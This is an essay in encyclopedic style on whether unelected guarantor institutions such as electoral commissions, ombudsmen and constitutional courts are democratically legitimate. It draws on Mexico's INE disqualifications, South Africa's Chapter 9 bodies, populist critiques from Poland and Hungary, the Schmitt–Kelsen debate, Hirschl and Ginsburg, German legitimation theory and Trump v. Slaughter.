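# Democratic Legitimacy Objections to Unelected Guarantor Institutions

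## What guarantor institutions are and why their legitimacy is disputed

Guarantor institutions are public bodies that a constitution sets up to protect one particular norm against the politicians who have reason to break it. Electoral commissions are the standard example. Others include anti-corruption agencies, auditors-general, human rights commissions and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against the state. Lawyers often loosely call them the "fourth branch", alongside the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. In recent decades they have multiplied and spread to new subjects, and constitution-makers increasingly write them into the constitution, as Hickey and Rivera observe in *Independent Institutions*. Their members are usually appointed rather than elected, yet they can check elected officials. Critics therefore dispute their democratic legitimacy, meaning the right to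 exercise public power that comes from its connection to citizens as political equals.

Mexico had such a dispute in the spring of 2021. Its National Electoral Institute (INE), which supervises elections, barred two candidates of the governing party, Morena, from running for governor, Félix Salgado in Guerrero and Raúl Morón in Michoacán. Neither had reported his pre-campaign spending, and the general electoral law does not let a candidate register without that report, as Dillon (2021) explained in *INE Rules Against Candidacy of Félix Salgado*. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Morena's founder, called the first ruling "an attack on democracy", according to the Associated Press (2021). The Federal Electoral Tribunal, a specialised court, ordered the INE to reassess, and the INE's council stood by its decision. The tribunal then upheld it, with six of seven judges against Salgado and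 five against Morón. Each candidate had failed to report less than 20,000 pesos (about US$1,000), according to Mexico News Daily's *Electoral court confirms 2 candidates for governor out of the running*.

López Obrador asked why the INE would not let the people of the two states judge a bad candidate for themselves. Lorenzo Córdova, the institute's president, replied that it had to apply the law and that the two men could have kept their places by obeying it (*Elections body ratifies disqualification of candidates*, Mexico News Daily). Córdova had a point, since an elected Congress had passed the rule. But the council split six to five on Morón (*Elections body rejects candidates for governor*, Mexico News Daily), which suggests that the law left room for judgment. Councillors who had never stood for election used that judgment to take a candidate away from the voters of Michoacán by one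 vote.

Morena also suspected partisanship. The INE barred 61 candidates for lesser offices at the same time, at least 42 of them Morena's. That count is weak evidence of bias unless we know how many candidates from each party had broken the rule. Morena still won the governorship of Guerrero, where Salgado's daughter Evelyn ran in his place and took office that October.

López Obrador promised to reform the INE. Saavedra Herrera (2026), in *Bargaining Among Partners*, counts three failed attempts by him to change the electoral system, one of which lacked opposition votes and another of which the Supreme Court struck down for procedural violations. His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, lost a vote on her own electoral overhaul in March 2026, although 259 voted in favour and 234 against, because a constitutional amendment needs two thirds. A narrower amendment, which among other things capped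 the pay of electoral officials, did pass. This kind of protection from change by an ordinary majority is called entrenchment. It makes the question of legitimacy harder, because citizens who dislike what such a body does cannot simply elect a government to rewrite its powers.

### Khaitan's definition

The constitutional theorist Tarun Khaitan gave the most exact definition of a guarantor institution in 2021, and he restates it in *A Fourth Branch of the State?* (2023). He defines it as a tailor-made constitutional institution, with "material as well as expressive capacities", whose function is to provide a credible and lasting guarantee of a specific constitutional norm that does not enforce itself.

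The last element explains the others. A norm is self-enforcing when those in power are both willing and able to carry it out. States readily keep public order because disorder threatens them. The rule that a government must hold a fair election, and leave if it loses, requires those in power to act against their own interest, and they control the machinery for carrying it out. Mark Tushnet builds his case in *The new fourth branch* on a similar worry, that the three traditional branches may not be enough where parties govern.

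Khaitan calls a guarantor institution "constitutional" when both the norm it protects and the institution itself have constitutional standing. If only the norm had that standing, a government unable to repeal it could still abolish the institution or cut its funding. He does not require a written text, and suggests that Australia's Electoral Commission may qualify because political practice protects its independence from parties. He calls the British Electoral Commission only a "putative" guarantor because the government of the day could erode its independence by ordinary statute, as he says it did in the Elections Act 2022.

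Guarantor institutions are "tailor-made" in that the design of each depends on the norm it protects. One may be a single official with a small office, another a commission with staff in every district. Specialisation also affects how their members reason. Khaitan expects people whose whole job is to protect one norm to give it great, often decisive, weight against other values. A legislature might well have asked whether a missing report on less than US$1,000 was worth depriving a state of its leading party's candidate, but an electoral commission has much less reason to do so. Tushnet counts this "mission commitment" as a fault, whereas Khaitan treats it as a defining feature with good and bad consequences.

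Guarantor institutions usually need both expressive and material capacity. Expressive capacity is the ability to make pronouncements, as a court does when it gives judgment or a minister does when issuing an order. Material capacity is the ability to change things physically, such as by counting ballots, sending inspectors or searching an office.

For Khaitan, a "credible and enduring" guarantee need not remove every risk, but it must reduce the foreseeable ones enough to matter. A captured commission, which a party controls even though it is independent on paper, guarantees nothing and may even do harm by making a rigged vote look respectable.

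### Regulators and courts

Constitutional theory since Montesquieu had held that the three branches did everything a government could do, as Tushnet (2021) recalls in *Why a Fourth Branch?*. Ordinary regulators of energy, medicine or banking fit that picture well enough, as parts of the executive with some freedom from ministers. Many of them make rules, investigate and punish, as guarantors do, but Khaitan distinguishes guarantors by their constitutional status. Most regulators of the professions have no such status. A welfare regulator may protect a constitutional right to housing but exist only under an ordinary statute. More rarely, the constitution protects the body but leaves the government free to change the rules the body applies. Khaitan gives public service appointment commissions as a possible example.

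The term "fourth branch" is ambiguous, because in the United States it has long meant regulatory agencies that Congress creates by statute. Kuo (2026), in *Post-2026-ICON•S*, contrasts the two senses and describes how vulnerable the American agencies have proved. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in the summer of 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to stop presidents from dismissing the heads of such agencies at will. The Court read the constitution as forbidding the independence that statute had given these agencies, with a narrow exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

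Constitutional courts also differ from guarantors. They have full constitutional protection, but they look after the whole constitution and have to weigh all of its demands. They depend on others to carry out their judgments, so a court that orders a fresh election cannot easily run it.

Courts nonetheless come up repeatedly in arguments about guarantors. Much of the philosophical case against unelected power developed as a case against judges, and a good deal of it applies to any guardian, meaning an unelected body, whether court or guarantor, that can check elected officials. Courts and guarantors also work together. The INE's ruling stood because a tribunal upheld it, and South Africa's best-known guarantor would have lost its biggest dispute without the Constitutional Court.

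### South Africa's Chapter 9 and the choice of members

Guarantor institutions existed before South Africa's 1996 constitution, but that constitution became the model for many later ones. Khaitan traces the design to the bargain that ended apartheid. The outgoing white government and the liberation movements agreed on principles in an interim constitution. An elected assembly then wrote the permanent text, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it followed the principles. One principle required an independent Auditor-General and an independent Public Protector, the country's ombudsman. Among other faults, the Court found that the first draft did not meet this requirement because a simple majority of the assembly's members could dismiss the Public Protector, so the drafters raised the threshold. Kenya, Nepal and other countries in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia have since set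 up comparable institutions.

Chapter 9 of South Africa's constitution, titled *State Institutions Supporting Constitutional Democracy*, lists six bodies: the Public Protector, the Auditor-General, the Electoral Commission, the Human Rights Commission, the Commission for Gender Equality, and a commission for the rights of cultural, religious and linguistic communities. All are "subject only to the Constitution and the law" and must report to the National Assembly at least once a year.

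Elected politicians choose most of the members. Candidates are nominated by a committee on which every party in the Assembly has seats in proportion to its strength. The Assembly then votes, and the President appoints those the Assembly recommends. A Public Protector or Auditor-General needs the support of 60 per cent of the Assembly's members, but an electoral commissioner needs only a majority. The lower threshold is curious, since a governing party has most to lose in elections. A party with more than half the seats can approve its preferred electoral commissioners in the final vote, even if the other parties on the committee object.

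Taiwan's experience suggests that an opposition veto meant to keep a commission out of one party's control can also leave half its seats vacant. The Central Election Commission, a statutory body, was down to four commissioners in November 2025, one short of its quorum. According to Kuo, the opposition parties that control the legislature held up seven nominations until March 2026, including three they had proposed themselves, and then filled four places. In July they rejected all three of the government's next nominees, though the commission kept its quorum.

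### What kind of legitimacy is at stake

People who argue about legitimacy often mean different things by it. An institution is morally legitimate if it has the right to wield its power, and sociologically legitimate if people accept that it does. It can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A government that controls the press might persuade nearly everyone to trust a commission it has captured, and an honest commission might lose half the country's trust by ruling against a popular politician. In 2021 López Obrador made a sociological claim when he said he had no confidence in the INE, and a moral one, which opinion polls could not have settled, when he said that in a democracy the people decide.

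Kuo also warns against confusing legitimacy with accountability, which is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. An official might be properly appointed through a chain of elected officials and then answer to nobody. In his view, both the American ruling and the Taiwanese appointment system go wrong on this point. The mistake in the Taiwanese system is to treat formal democratic authorization as sufficient for institutional legitimacy.

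In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which decisions have when they reflect what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which they have when they solve citizens' problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput, or process, legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-makers are open, take in the views of those affected and account for what they do. The Mexican dispute involved all three. López Obrador objected to the input, since voters had no say. Salgado objected to the process, saying that he had given his figures to Morena in time, that the party had failed to pass them on, and that the INE never warned him before cancelling his registration. The best defence of the INE rests largely on output, because voters cannot weigh a candidate's backers if he may conceal what he spends.

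The case for guarantor institutions usually looks strongest when it rests on their results, but it is weaker than it appears because someone has to decide which results count as good. If citizens disagree about that, as they did in Guerrero, citing results only shifts the dispute to what counts as a good result.

Lawyers had already worked through the same problem with judges. Alexander Bickel named it the counter-majoritarian difficulty in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). When the US Supreme Court strikes down a statute, he argued, it defeats the will of representatives whom living people elected. The difficulty remains even if the Court is enforcing the people's own constitution, because the people who ratified it are not the people whose representatives have just lost. Bickel did not want to abolish judicial review. He thought judges could uphold lasting principles that legislators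 under daily pressure neglect, provided they used the power sparingly. His difficulty applies imperfectly to guarantors. The INE's action is easier to justify because it applied a statute, whereas Bickel's judges annul one. But many guarantors can open an inquiry on their own initiative and have the staff to pursue it, while a court must wait for someone to bring it a dispute.

### A scale of powers

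How much the dispute over legitimacy matters depends on the body's powers. An auditor who publishes an embarrassing report and a tribunal that dismisses a prime minister are both unelected checks on elected power, but it would be odd to demand the same justification from each. Five powers, ranked from weakest to strongest, cover most cases.

| Power | What the body can do | What elected officials can still do | Example |
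|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Put findings and criticism before the public | Ignore them and take the political cost | South Africa's Auditor-General, whose reports must all be public |
| Investigate | Compel officials to hand over information | Decline to act on the findings | South Africa's Human Rights Commission, which must require state bodies to account for their work on housing, health care and other rights |
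| Delay | Hold up a measure for a time | Go ahead once the time has passed | Britain's House of Lords, which is unelected but no guarantor, and which can hold up most bills for about a year |
| Decide bindingly | Settle a matter with legal force | Comply, go to court, or try to change the law | The INE refusing to register a candidate |
| Remove from office | Dismiss an elected official | Appeal, if an appeal exists, or wait for the next election | Thailand's Constitutional Court, which has dismissed several prime ministers |

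Disqualifying a candidate ranks near the top of the fourth level. It leaves the rest of the ballot intact, but it takes away an option before voters can choose it, much as removal from office cancels a choice they have already made.

The levels describe legal power, which does not always match influence. In 2014 Thuli Madonsela, then South Africa's Public Protector, found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from a state-funded upgrade of his residence, and she told him to repay the excess. He refused, and a parliamentary inquiry controlled by his party cleared him. The Constitutional Court then held that her instruction had legal force and that both Zuma and the National Assembly had failed in their constitutional duties. A later report from the Public Protector's office called for a full inquiry into the influence of the Guptas, a business family close to Zuma, and he resigned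 in early 2018. Khaitan credits the office, which had no power to dismiss a president, with catalysing his fall. He admits that this is a simplification, since street protests and dwindling support among Zuma's own members of parliament also drove him out.

Khaitan presented his definition in 2021 as a conceptual account and does not claim that it justifies these institutions. He left open what problems of legitimation they raise and whether they are desirable at all. The definition is also neutral about which norm an institution protects. Calling a body a guarantor is therefore not an argument in its favour. The definition covers, for example, Iran's Guardian Council, which protects the Islamic character of the state and vets presidential candidates.

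He partly answers this by suggesting that a guarantor is legitimate only if the norm it protects is legitimate and its design makes it reasonably effective. He adds that it is likely to win acceptance only if some of the parties that lost the last election trust it. His later chapter, *Guarantor (or the So-called "Fourth Branch") Institutions* (2025), compares guarantors to trustees more than to agents. An agent follows instructions, whereas a trustee uses her own judgment for someone else's benefit. *Fourth-Branch Institutions and Political Oppositions* (2025) describes a similar "trust-type mandate", which arises partly from distrust of the political branches. But a trustee needs someone entitled to appoint her and terms that bind her, and citizens who disagree about those terms may reasonably ask why they should have a trustee at all.

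## The objection that independent bodies serve an entrenched elite

Populists complain more bluntly that such trustees work for somebody else. They argue that the people are sovereign and elections express their will, but judges and commissioners from a narrow class stop the winners from carrying it out. *The Populist Challenge to Constitutional Democracy* (Pinelli 2011) defines populism as an ideology which holds that the political class has lost touch with what the people really want, and which promises to give them back their voice through new leaders or parties. Right-wing politicians have pressed the complaint hardest in Poland and Hungary, where they made it government policy, but the left has a version of it too.

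### Kaczyński's "legal impossibilism"

Jarosław Kaczyński, whose Law and Justice party (PiS) governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, argued in a speech in Kraków in February 2010 that no parliament can create the rule of law by decree, because it depends on the society around it. Mazur (2016), in *Jarosław Kaczyński*, reconstructs the speech with some sympathy. Kaczyński thought the rule of law required four things that Poland lacked: enough rival forces that none could use the law as its tool, an elite with roots in society that valued law for its own sake, judges free of ties to the old regime, and media varied enough to expose abuses.

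Kaczyński blamed the way communism ended for what he called "impossibilism", an inability to punish the powerful, cure social ills or carry out large collective projects. The communist state had created the Constitutional Tribunal, the ombudsman and the administrative courts in the 1980s. Then, in December 1989, a parliament with only 35 per cent of its members freely elected declared Poland a democratic state under the rule of law. Lawyers read the clause as protecting rights that people already held. In Kaczyński's view, those with most to protect had done well under communism, so the constitution kept blocking governments that wanted to dismantle the old system. Blokker (2017) reports in *Populism as a Constitutional Project* that "legal impossibilism" became the Polish label for a liberal legal system that gets in the way of collective goals.

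The historical part of this case had weakened long before PiS acted on it. Half of the Tribunal's seats were due for replacement soon after the partly free elections of June 1989, according to the European Center for Populism Studies, and Mazur considers the diagnosis at least fifteen years out of date. He also rejects the charge that Civic Platform, the party in power until 2015, ran the Tribunal. He says its judges cared less about what politicians thought of them than about what equally distinguished lawyers did. During the 1990s, when parliament was fragmented and the law vague, they drew far-reaching conclusions from the rule-of-law clause and became, in effect, co-authors of the political system. This is a better objection than party bias because judges with the same training and values can close off a policy for years without anyone instructing them to.

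PiS also had a genuine grievance about appointments. An act of June 2015 let the outgoing majority choose five new judges, and the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *The constitutional crisis in Poland 2015-2016* (2022) traces the crisis to that provision. Three of the seats became vacant on 6 November, but the other two not until December, well after PiS had won the election of 25 October. Civic Platform filled all five. The Tribunal itself held that the old parliament had no right to fill the two December seats. By then the new parliament had elected five judges of its own, three of them to seats that already had lawful holders.

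### Orbán's illiberal state

Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, gave the best-known defence of an illiberal state in *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Speech at the 25th Bálványos Summer Free University* (2014). Liberals hold that people may do anything that does not infringe the freedom of others. Orbán said that because Hungary had appointed nobody to decide where infringement begins, the strongest decided. Banks, for example, changed the interest on people's mortgages halfway through the term. He added that liberal governments had failed to protect public property, keep the country out of debt or save families from ruinous foreign-currency loans. He said Hungary would therefore build a state that respected freedom but did not make liberalism its organising idea, and that it would still be a democracy.

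He named as obstacles organisations that took foreign money, whose staff he called "paid political activists", and officials who handed out European Union funds while earning EU salaries several times higher than Hungarian ones. He said that these people, unlike elected leaders, had no mandate to run the state. He did not mention the courts, perhaps because he had little left to fear from them. Halmai (2014), in *Illiberal democracy and beyond in Hungary*, observed that the Constitutional Court, the ombudsman and the media councils still existed but that their power was strongly limited.

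Suuronen (2025) analysed Orbán's speeches from 2014 to 2023 and concluded that an illiberal ideology drives his politics, contrary to those who see only opportunism. Orbán's argument therefore deserves an answer on its merits. If the strong win whenever nobody independent sets the limits, that is a reason to have an independent body set them, usually an ombudsman or a court. The weak point is that Orbán gave no reason why the government, which is stronger than any bank, should set them instead.

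### The left's version

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes a related complaint from the left in *On the Political* (2005) and *For a Left Populism* (2018). She sees politics as a contest between projects that cannot all be satisfied. She argues that from the 1990s the main parties of left and right came to accept much the same market economics and treated the remaining questions as technical matters for experts. Voters could still change their government but had little hope of changing its policies, and right-wing populists gained support from their frustration. Mouffe wants the left to respond by building its own popular majority against the rich and powerful.

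She does not want that majority to abandon liberal institutions or suppress its opponents, who remain adversaries with a right to fight back. She objects to removing disputed questions from political contest. This objection clearly applies to a central bank that treats low inflation as beyond argument, since low inflation helps some people and puts others out of work. It hardly applies to an electoral commission that counts votes honestly, because honest counting keeps the contest going.

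### Whether anyone may stand between the people and their leader

Populist speeches tend to mix a strong claim with a moderate one. The strong claim is that no institution may stand between the people and the leader they have chosen. Kornel Morawiecki, a senior member of the Polish parliament, came close to making it when he said, in words Blokker quotes, that "the good of the nation is above the law". The moderate claim is that a particular group has gained control of these particular bodies. Anyone who makes it needs evidence about who appoints the members and whom their decisions favour. A fairer way of choosing members would meet the moderate claim, but no appointment rule could meet the strong one.

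The strong claim assumes that the people have a single will, but elections do not produce one. Łętowska and Wiewiórowska Domagalska report in *A "good" Change in the Polish Constitutional Tribunal?* that in 2015 PiS won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house with 37.58 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 50.92 per cent, which means that fewer than one in five eligible voters chose it. This result entitled PiS to govern, as similar results have entitled many other parties, but it hardly showed what the nation wanted. Blokker criticises populists for treating the majority as a permanent social group, when a majority in a democracy is a temporary alliance that the next election may break up. He adds that they offer government for the people but not necessarily by them, since a leader who is supposed to embody the people already has little need to consult citizens.

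The strong claim also has a more scholarly precedent in a dispute between the lawyers Carl Schmitt and Hans Kelsen. Germany's 1919 constitution did not make clear who had the final say on its meaning. Schmitt addressed the question in a 1929 essay and in his book *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931). He argued that a judge's authority comes from applying a settled rule to the facts of a case. When people disagree about what the constitution means, there is no settled rule to apply, so whoever resolves the disagreement makes a political decision. Schmitt thought that giving such cases to a court would draw it into politics. He also ruled out parliament as the guardian, because parties and organised interests had divided it among themselves. He chose the president, who was elected by the whole people for seven years and could dissolve parliament and rule by emergency decree. For these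 reasons, Schmitt argued, only the president could represent the unity of the people against the factions.

Kelsen, who had helped to design Austria's constitutional court and had sat on it, replied the same year in *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He argued that a constitution exists mainly to limit those who hold power, and that a president with emergency powers is among those most likely to break it. Schmitt was therefore making the president judge in his own case. Kelsen also denied that making political choices disqualifies a court. People go to court because the meaning of a rule is in doubt, so all judging involves some choice, and barring courts from constitutional cases on that ground would mean barring them from most others. He regarded the unity of the people as a fiction that covered up real conflicts of interest, and added that presidents too owe their election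 to parties.

Events soon counted against Schmitt's view that the president should guard the constitution. In 1932 President Hindenburg used his emergency powers to depose the elected government of Prussia, and Schmitt was among the lawyers who defended the move in court. In February 1933 Hindenburg signed the decree for Hitler's government that suspended civil liberties. Courts did not do well either. The German court left most of the Prussian takeover in place, and the Austrian government had already ended the terms of Kelsen and his fellow judges in 1930, after rulings on remarriage that angered the governing party. Kelsen was right that the president should not be the guardian, but he had no good answer to a government willing to replace the judges.

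Hans Kelsen, the leading defender of constitutional courts, conceded a point that helps the moderate critic. In a 1928 lecture he warned that a constitution telling its court to enforce ideals as vague as justice or freedom would give the court a power that belonged to parliament. Poland's clause about a democratic state under the rule of law is a good example of such language. Kelsen had thus foreseen Kaczyński's complaint about what the judges had made of that clause.

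### Hirschl on threatened elites

Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, gives the moderate claim a scholarly form. He asks why politicians who control a parliament would hand power to judges. He argues that the usual answers, the spread of democracy and the world's greater regard for human rights after 1945, do not explain the timing. Canada, New Zealand, Israel and Britain all strengthened judicial protection of rights between 1982 and 1998 without any change of regime, and a general commitment to rights leaves unclear why they did not act a decade or two earlier. He also does not think judicial review is a reliable sign of respect for liberty, since Norway and Sweden were never keen on it and their citizens were no less free.

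Hirschl attributes the shift of power to the courts to the self-interest of three groups: politicians from a dominant elite that felt threatened, powerful economic interests, and senior judges who stood to gain authority. An elite that expects to lose elections to rising groups can protect its policies by moving decisions to the courts. According to Moure's note on Hirschl's book *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), this works best for the elite if it controls judicial appointments and can be fairly sure that the rulings will suit it.

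Hirschl had developed the thesis from four cases in *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000). In South Africa, the most striking case, the white government resisted a bill of rights for as long as it could count on staying in power, then accepted one as majority rule approached. In Israel, the old secular establishment was losing ground to religious voters and to Jews of Middle Eastern and North African origin. In 1992 the 120-member parliament passed a basic law on human dignity by 32 votes to 21, and the Supreme Court later relied on such laws to claim the power to annul statutes. On this reading, Canada's Charter of 1982 helped the federal government counter Quebec nationalism.

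The remaining case, New Zealand, fits less well, because its Bill of Rights Act of 1990 forbids the courts to strike down statutes. Canada's Charter lets legislatures override many of its rights for renewable five-year periods. Voters therefore kept the final say in two of the four cases, which an elite trying to put its interests beyond their reach would have had reason to prevent.

### Ginsburg on insurance

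On a rival account, politicians create independent courts as insurance, because they do not know whether they will win the elections that follow a new constitution. Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that a strong court lets the losers challenge the winners. The court will also restrain the politicians who created it if they win, so creating one is worthwhile only if they have a real fear of losing. Courts should therefore be most powerful where the political future was most uncertain when they were designed. He tested this on Eastern Europe by comparing features of each court with the strength of the largest party in the legislature. His book *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applies the theory to Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. A strong court emerged in South Korea, where several evenly matched leaders negotiated the 1987 constitution.

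Attitudes toward such bodies can change quickly, as they did in Italy. In the assembly that wrote the post-war constitution, the Communists and Socialists opposed a constitutional court as an affront to popular sovereignty, while the Christian Democrats, unsure of their prospects, supported one. The Christian Democrats then won the 1948 election, and the court did not open until 1956. Once in opposition, the left championed the court.

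Hirschl's and Ginsburg's theories both predict that politicians will create strong guardians when they fear defeat, so the timing of a reform rarely shows which theory is right. If Hirschl is right, the guardians' decisions should keep favouring the same social group whoever wins elections, whereas if Ginsburg is right, they should protect whichever party is out of power, including parties the founders would have disliked. Ginsburg also expects the strongest courts in countries where no elite dominates and the parties are evenly matched, while Hirschl's theory gives no particular reason to expect strong courts there.

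In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg tested several explanations on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives adoption and no general evidence for the influence of ideas, federalism or international norms. This weakens the view that nations bind themselves out of respect for rights. It is less help in deciding between Hirschl and Ginsburg, who both start from politicians' fear of losing. Insurance against electoral defeat also does not explain the origins of some courts. Garlicki (2021), in *Constitutional Court of Poland*, begins the Polish court's history in 1982, when the communists had no competitive election to fear, although after the Solidarity protests they were certainly a threatened elite.

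Guarantor institutions outside the courts allow a better test of the objection. Mexico's electoral institute, the forerunner of the INE, won its independence from the government in 1996, when the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) was losing power after nearly seventy years of rule. In 2000 the institute organised the election that removed the PRI from the presidency, which suggests that its independence did not simply protect the ruling elite. In South Africa the Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical left party clearly distinct from the old white elite, took President Zuma to the Constitutional Court over the Public Protector's findings and won. Both cases support Ginsburg's view. In Thailand, however, the constitutional court sided with the military against Thaksin Shinawatra's elected government, as Ginsburg (2021) himself notes in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional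 Borrowing*. The elite objection is therefore true of some guardians and false of others, and critics have to establish it country by country.

Creating an independent body as insurance against losing power does not give it democratic legitimacy either. The politicians who create it do so for their own benefit, and entrenchment then binds citizens and later parties who had no part in the bargain. At most, the body may also protect those later parties when they lose.

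### Attacking the bodies, then filling them

Jan-Werner Müller replies to the populists in *What Is Populism?* (2016) by pointing to their conduct. He defines populists by their claim that they alone represent the real people, which implies that every opponent is illegitimate. They attack independent institutions as tools of the elite while in opposition, but once in office they keep the institutions and fill them with their own supporters. Pinelli had similarly noticed that populist parties stopped denouncing parliaments as soon as they won a majority.

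Poland supports Müller's argument. PiS did not abolish the Tribunal, and within two years it was useful to the government. In June 2017 it ruled that the existing method of choosing judges for the council that nominates judges was unconstitutional, and Parliament, where PiS had a majority, then took over the choice. Wolne Sądy's *How the CT solves PiS government's problems* counts this ruling among several favours to PiS. The Tribunal's supporters also adopted language that had been used against courts. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, by the Center for Fundamental Rights, a conservative think tank in Budapest, defends the Tribunal as guardian of the Polish constitution against "juristocracy". Hirschl had used the word for the rule of judges in general, but the paper uses it for liberal judges in European courts.

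This damages the strong claim, because people who really believed that no body should restrain the elected leader would not work so hard to control one. It does not refute the moderate claim. Even if Kaczyński acted in bad faith, that would not show that the old Tribunal had been neutral, and before PiS took office Civic Platform had tried to fill two seats it had no right to fill. Ginsburg thinks this temptation is nearly universal, since any institution with political power will attract politicians who want to control it. The struggle for control can continue after the populists leave, as it did in Hungary in 2026, when a new majority began removing Orbán's appointees.

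Bojan Bugarič and Mark Tushnet object that Müller makes populism a threat to constitutional democracy by definition, because he counts as populists only those who deny that their opponents are legitimate. Many movements that attack elites on behalf of ordinary people make no such denial. In *Power to the People* (2021) they argue that constitutionalism requires only majority rule, some entrenched rules and some independence for judges. A government may weaken a particular check that blocks its programme and still respect all three, so each case needs its own assessment. They agree with Müller about where Orbán's Hungary was heading. But Franklin Roosevelt also ran against entrenched wealth, and in 1937 he asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to a Supreme Court that had struck down central parts of the New Deal. Congress refused, and he accepted its decision.

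Blokker is less hopeful. He grants that left-wing populists in Latin America have sometimes involved citizens directly in writing constitutions, through elected assemblies, but he thinks populists of both kinds tend to exclude those who do not fit their idea of the people and to slide towards rule by a leader. The disagreement is partly about prediction, and Roosevelt's example does not settle it, because a Congress controlled by his own party was willing to refuse him. A populist government with a disciplined majority faces no such refusal, so whether it stops at weakening one check depends largely on its own restraint.

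## The objection that officials must answer to someone elected, and the case for delegation

German and American lawyers have developed an objection to independent bodies that does not depend on populism or on claims that an elite has captured them. It would apply even if every commissioner were honest and every appointment fair. It starts from the premise that public power belongs to the people. Since the people cannot staff the offices themselves, they elect a parliament or a president, who chooses ministers, who in turn appoint officials and tell them what to do. Officials can therefore trace their authority back to a vote, and voters who dislike what the officials do can replace the people at the top, who can then replace or redirect everyone below. A law that stops ministers from instructing or dismissing an official breaks this chain. On this argument, the official then has no right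 to use public power, however good the results, because no elected person controls its use.

### The German chain of legitimation

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, states that all state authority comes from the people. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional lawyer who sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1983 to 1996, built a theory on that sentence, most fully in a 1987 handbook chapter, *Demokratie als Verfassungsprinzip* (democracy as a constitutional principle). He distinguished three ways in which the people's authority can reach an official. Institutional legitimation comes from the constitution, which sets up the branch in which the official works, but Böckenförde did not think this was enough by itself. Personal legitimation comes from an unbroken chain of appointments leading back through parliament to the voters. Substantive legitimation concerns what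 officials do. It comes from statutes that bind them and from ministers who can instruct them and must answer to parliament. Strict statutes can partly make up for a missing power of instruction, which is how Böckenförde could accept independent judges.

By this measure, guarantors do better on how they are appointed than on how their decisions are controlled. South Africa's Public Protector takes office after a vote of the National Assembly, so her appointment traces back to elected representatives. But no minister may tell her what to investigate, and the constitution empowers her to look into "improper" conduct and take "appropriate" action, which leaves much to her judgment.

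The Federal Constitutional Court adopted much of this theory. In 1995 it ruled against a Schleswig-Holstein law that gave staff councils elected by public employees a say in almost every management decision and sent unresolved disputes to a board with binding powers. The judges reasoned that employees have no mandate from the people as a whole. The more a decision affected the public rather than the staff, the more firmly it had to rest with officials answerable to parliament. On a mixed board, most of the members, and most of those voting for any particular decision, had to owe their seats to the chain of appointment.

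The court relaxed this requirement in 2002 in a case about two water boards in and around the Ruhr, which the municipalities and firms that use the rivers help to run. It held that the constitution allows bodies outside the ordinary ministries and local government to have members who lack an unbroken chain, provided that a statute defines the bodies' tasks and powers clearly enough and officials who do have such a chain supervise them. In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about Germany's data-protection authorities, which EU law required to be completely independent. Germany argued that democracy required the government to supervise them. The EU court replied that parliament could still appoint their heads, define their powers and demand reports, and that courts could review their decisions.

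The German court had already made an exception for central banking. In its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, it acknowledged that an independent European Central Bank weakened the connection between voters and public power. It accepted this because parliament had amended the constitution to allow it, and because politicians who need short-term support tend to protect a currency less well. It added that the same reasoning did not apply to other fields. By 2019, when it ruled on the EU's system of banking supervision, the court was willing to accept other independent authorities, but it wanted a specific reason for each and some compensation for the loss of control, such as judicial review and reports to parliament.

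The later question of how much control remains, and why some of it is missing, is better because even an unbroken chain of ten appointments may give a voter no noticeable influence over the person at the end.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

American judges have moved in the opposite direction. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair business practices, it provided for five members with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The President could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these faults and said their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices sided with him and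 overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the clause of the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to a single President. Nobody can execute all the laws alone, so the President needs subordinates, and Roberts argued that he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts quoted James Madison, who told the first Congress in 1789 that officials at every level should depend on the President, and the President on the community, in a "chain of dependence". This chain lets voters assign blame. According to Roberts, the framers rejected an executive council because its members could have hidden behind one another. If Congress gives executive power to people the President cannot remove, voters no longer know whom to credit or vote out.

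Roberts also denied that independence takes an agency out of politics. He argued that an agency that escapes the President's control usually falls further under Congress's, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent. Slaughter had argued that Congress may protect officials wherever it reasonably thinks protection useful. Roberts saw nothing in that principle to prevent Congress from protecting officials at the environmental agency or in most of the Justice Department. This is a fair worry, although the dissent pointed out that Congress had done nothing of the kind in the ninety years since the 1935 precedent.

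Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts and added history that is awkward for defenders of expert agencies. William Humphrey, whose dismissal by President Franklin Roosevelt led to the 1935 case, apparently got his seat on the FTC through loyalty to the Republican Party and connections with the timber industry, and hardly at all through expertise.

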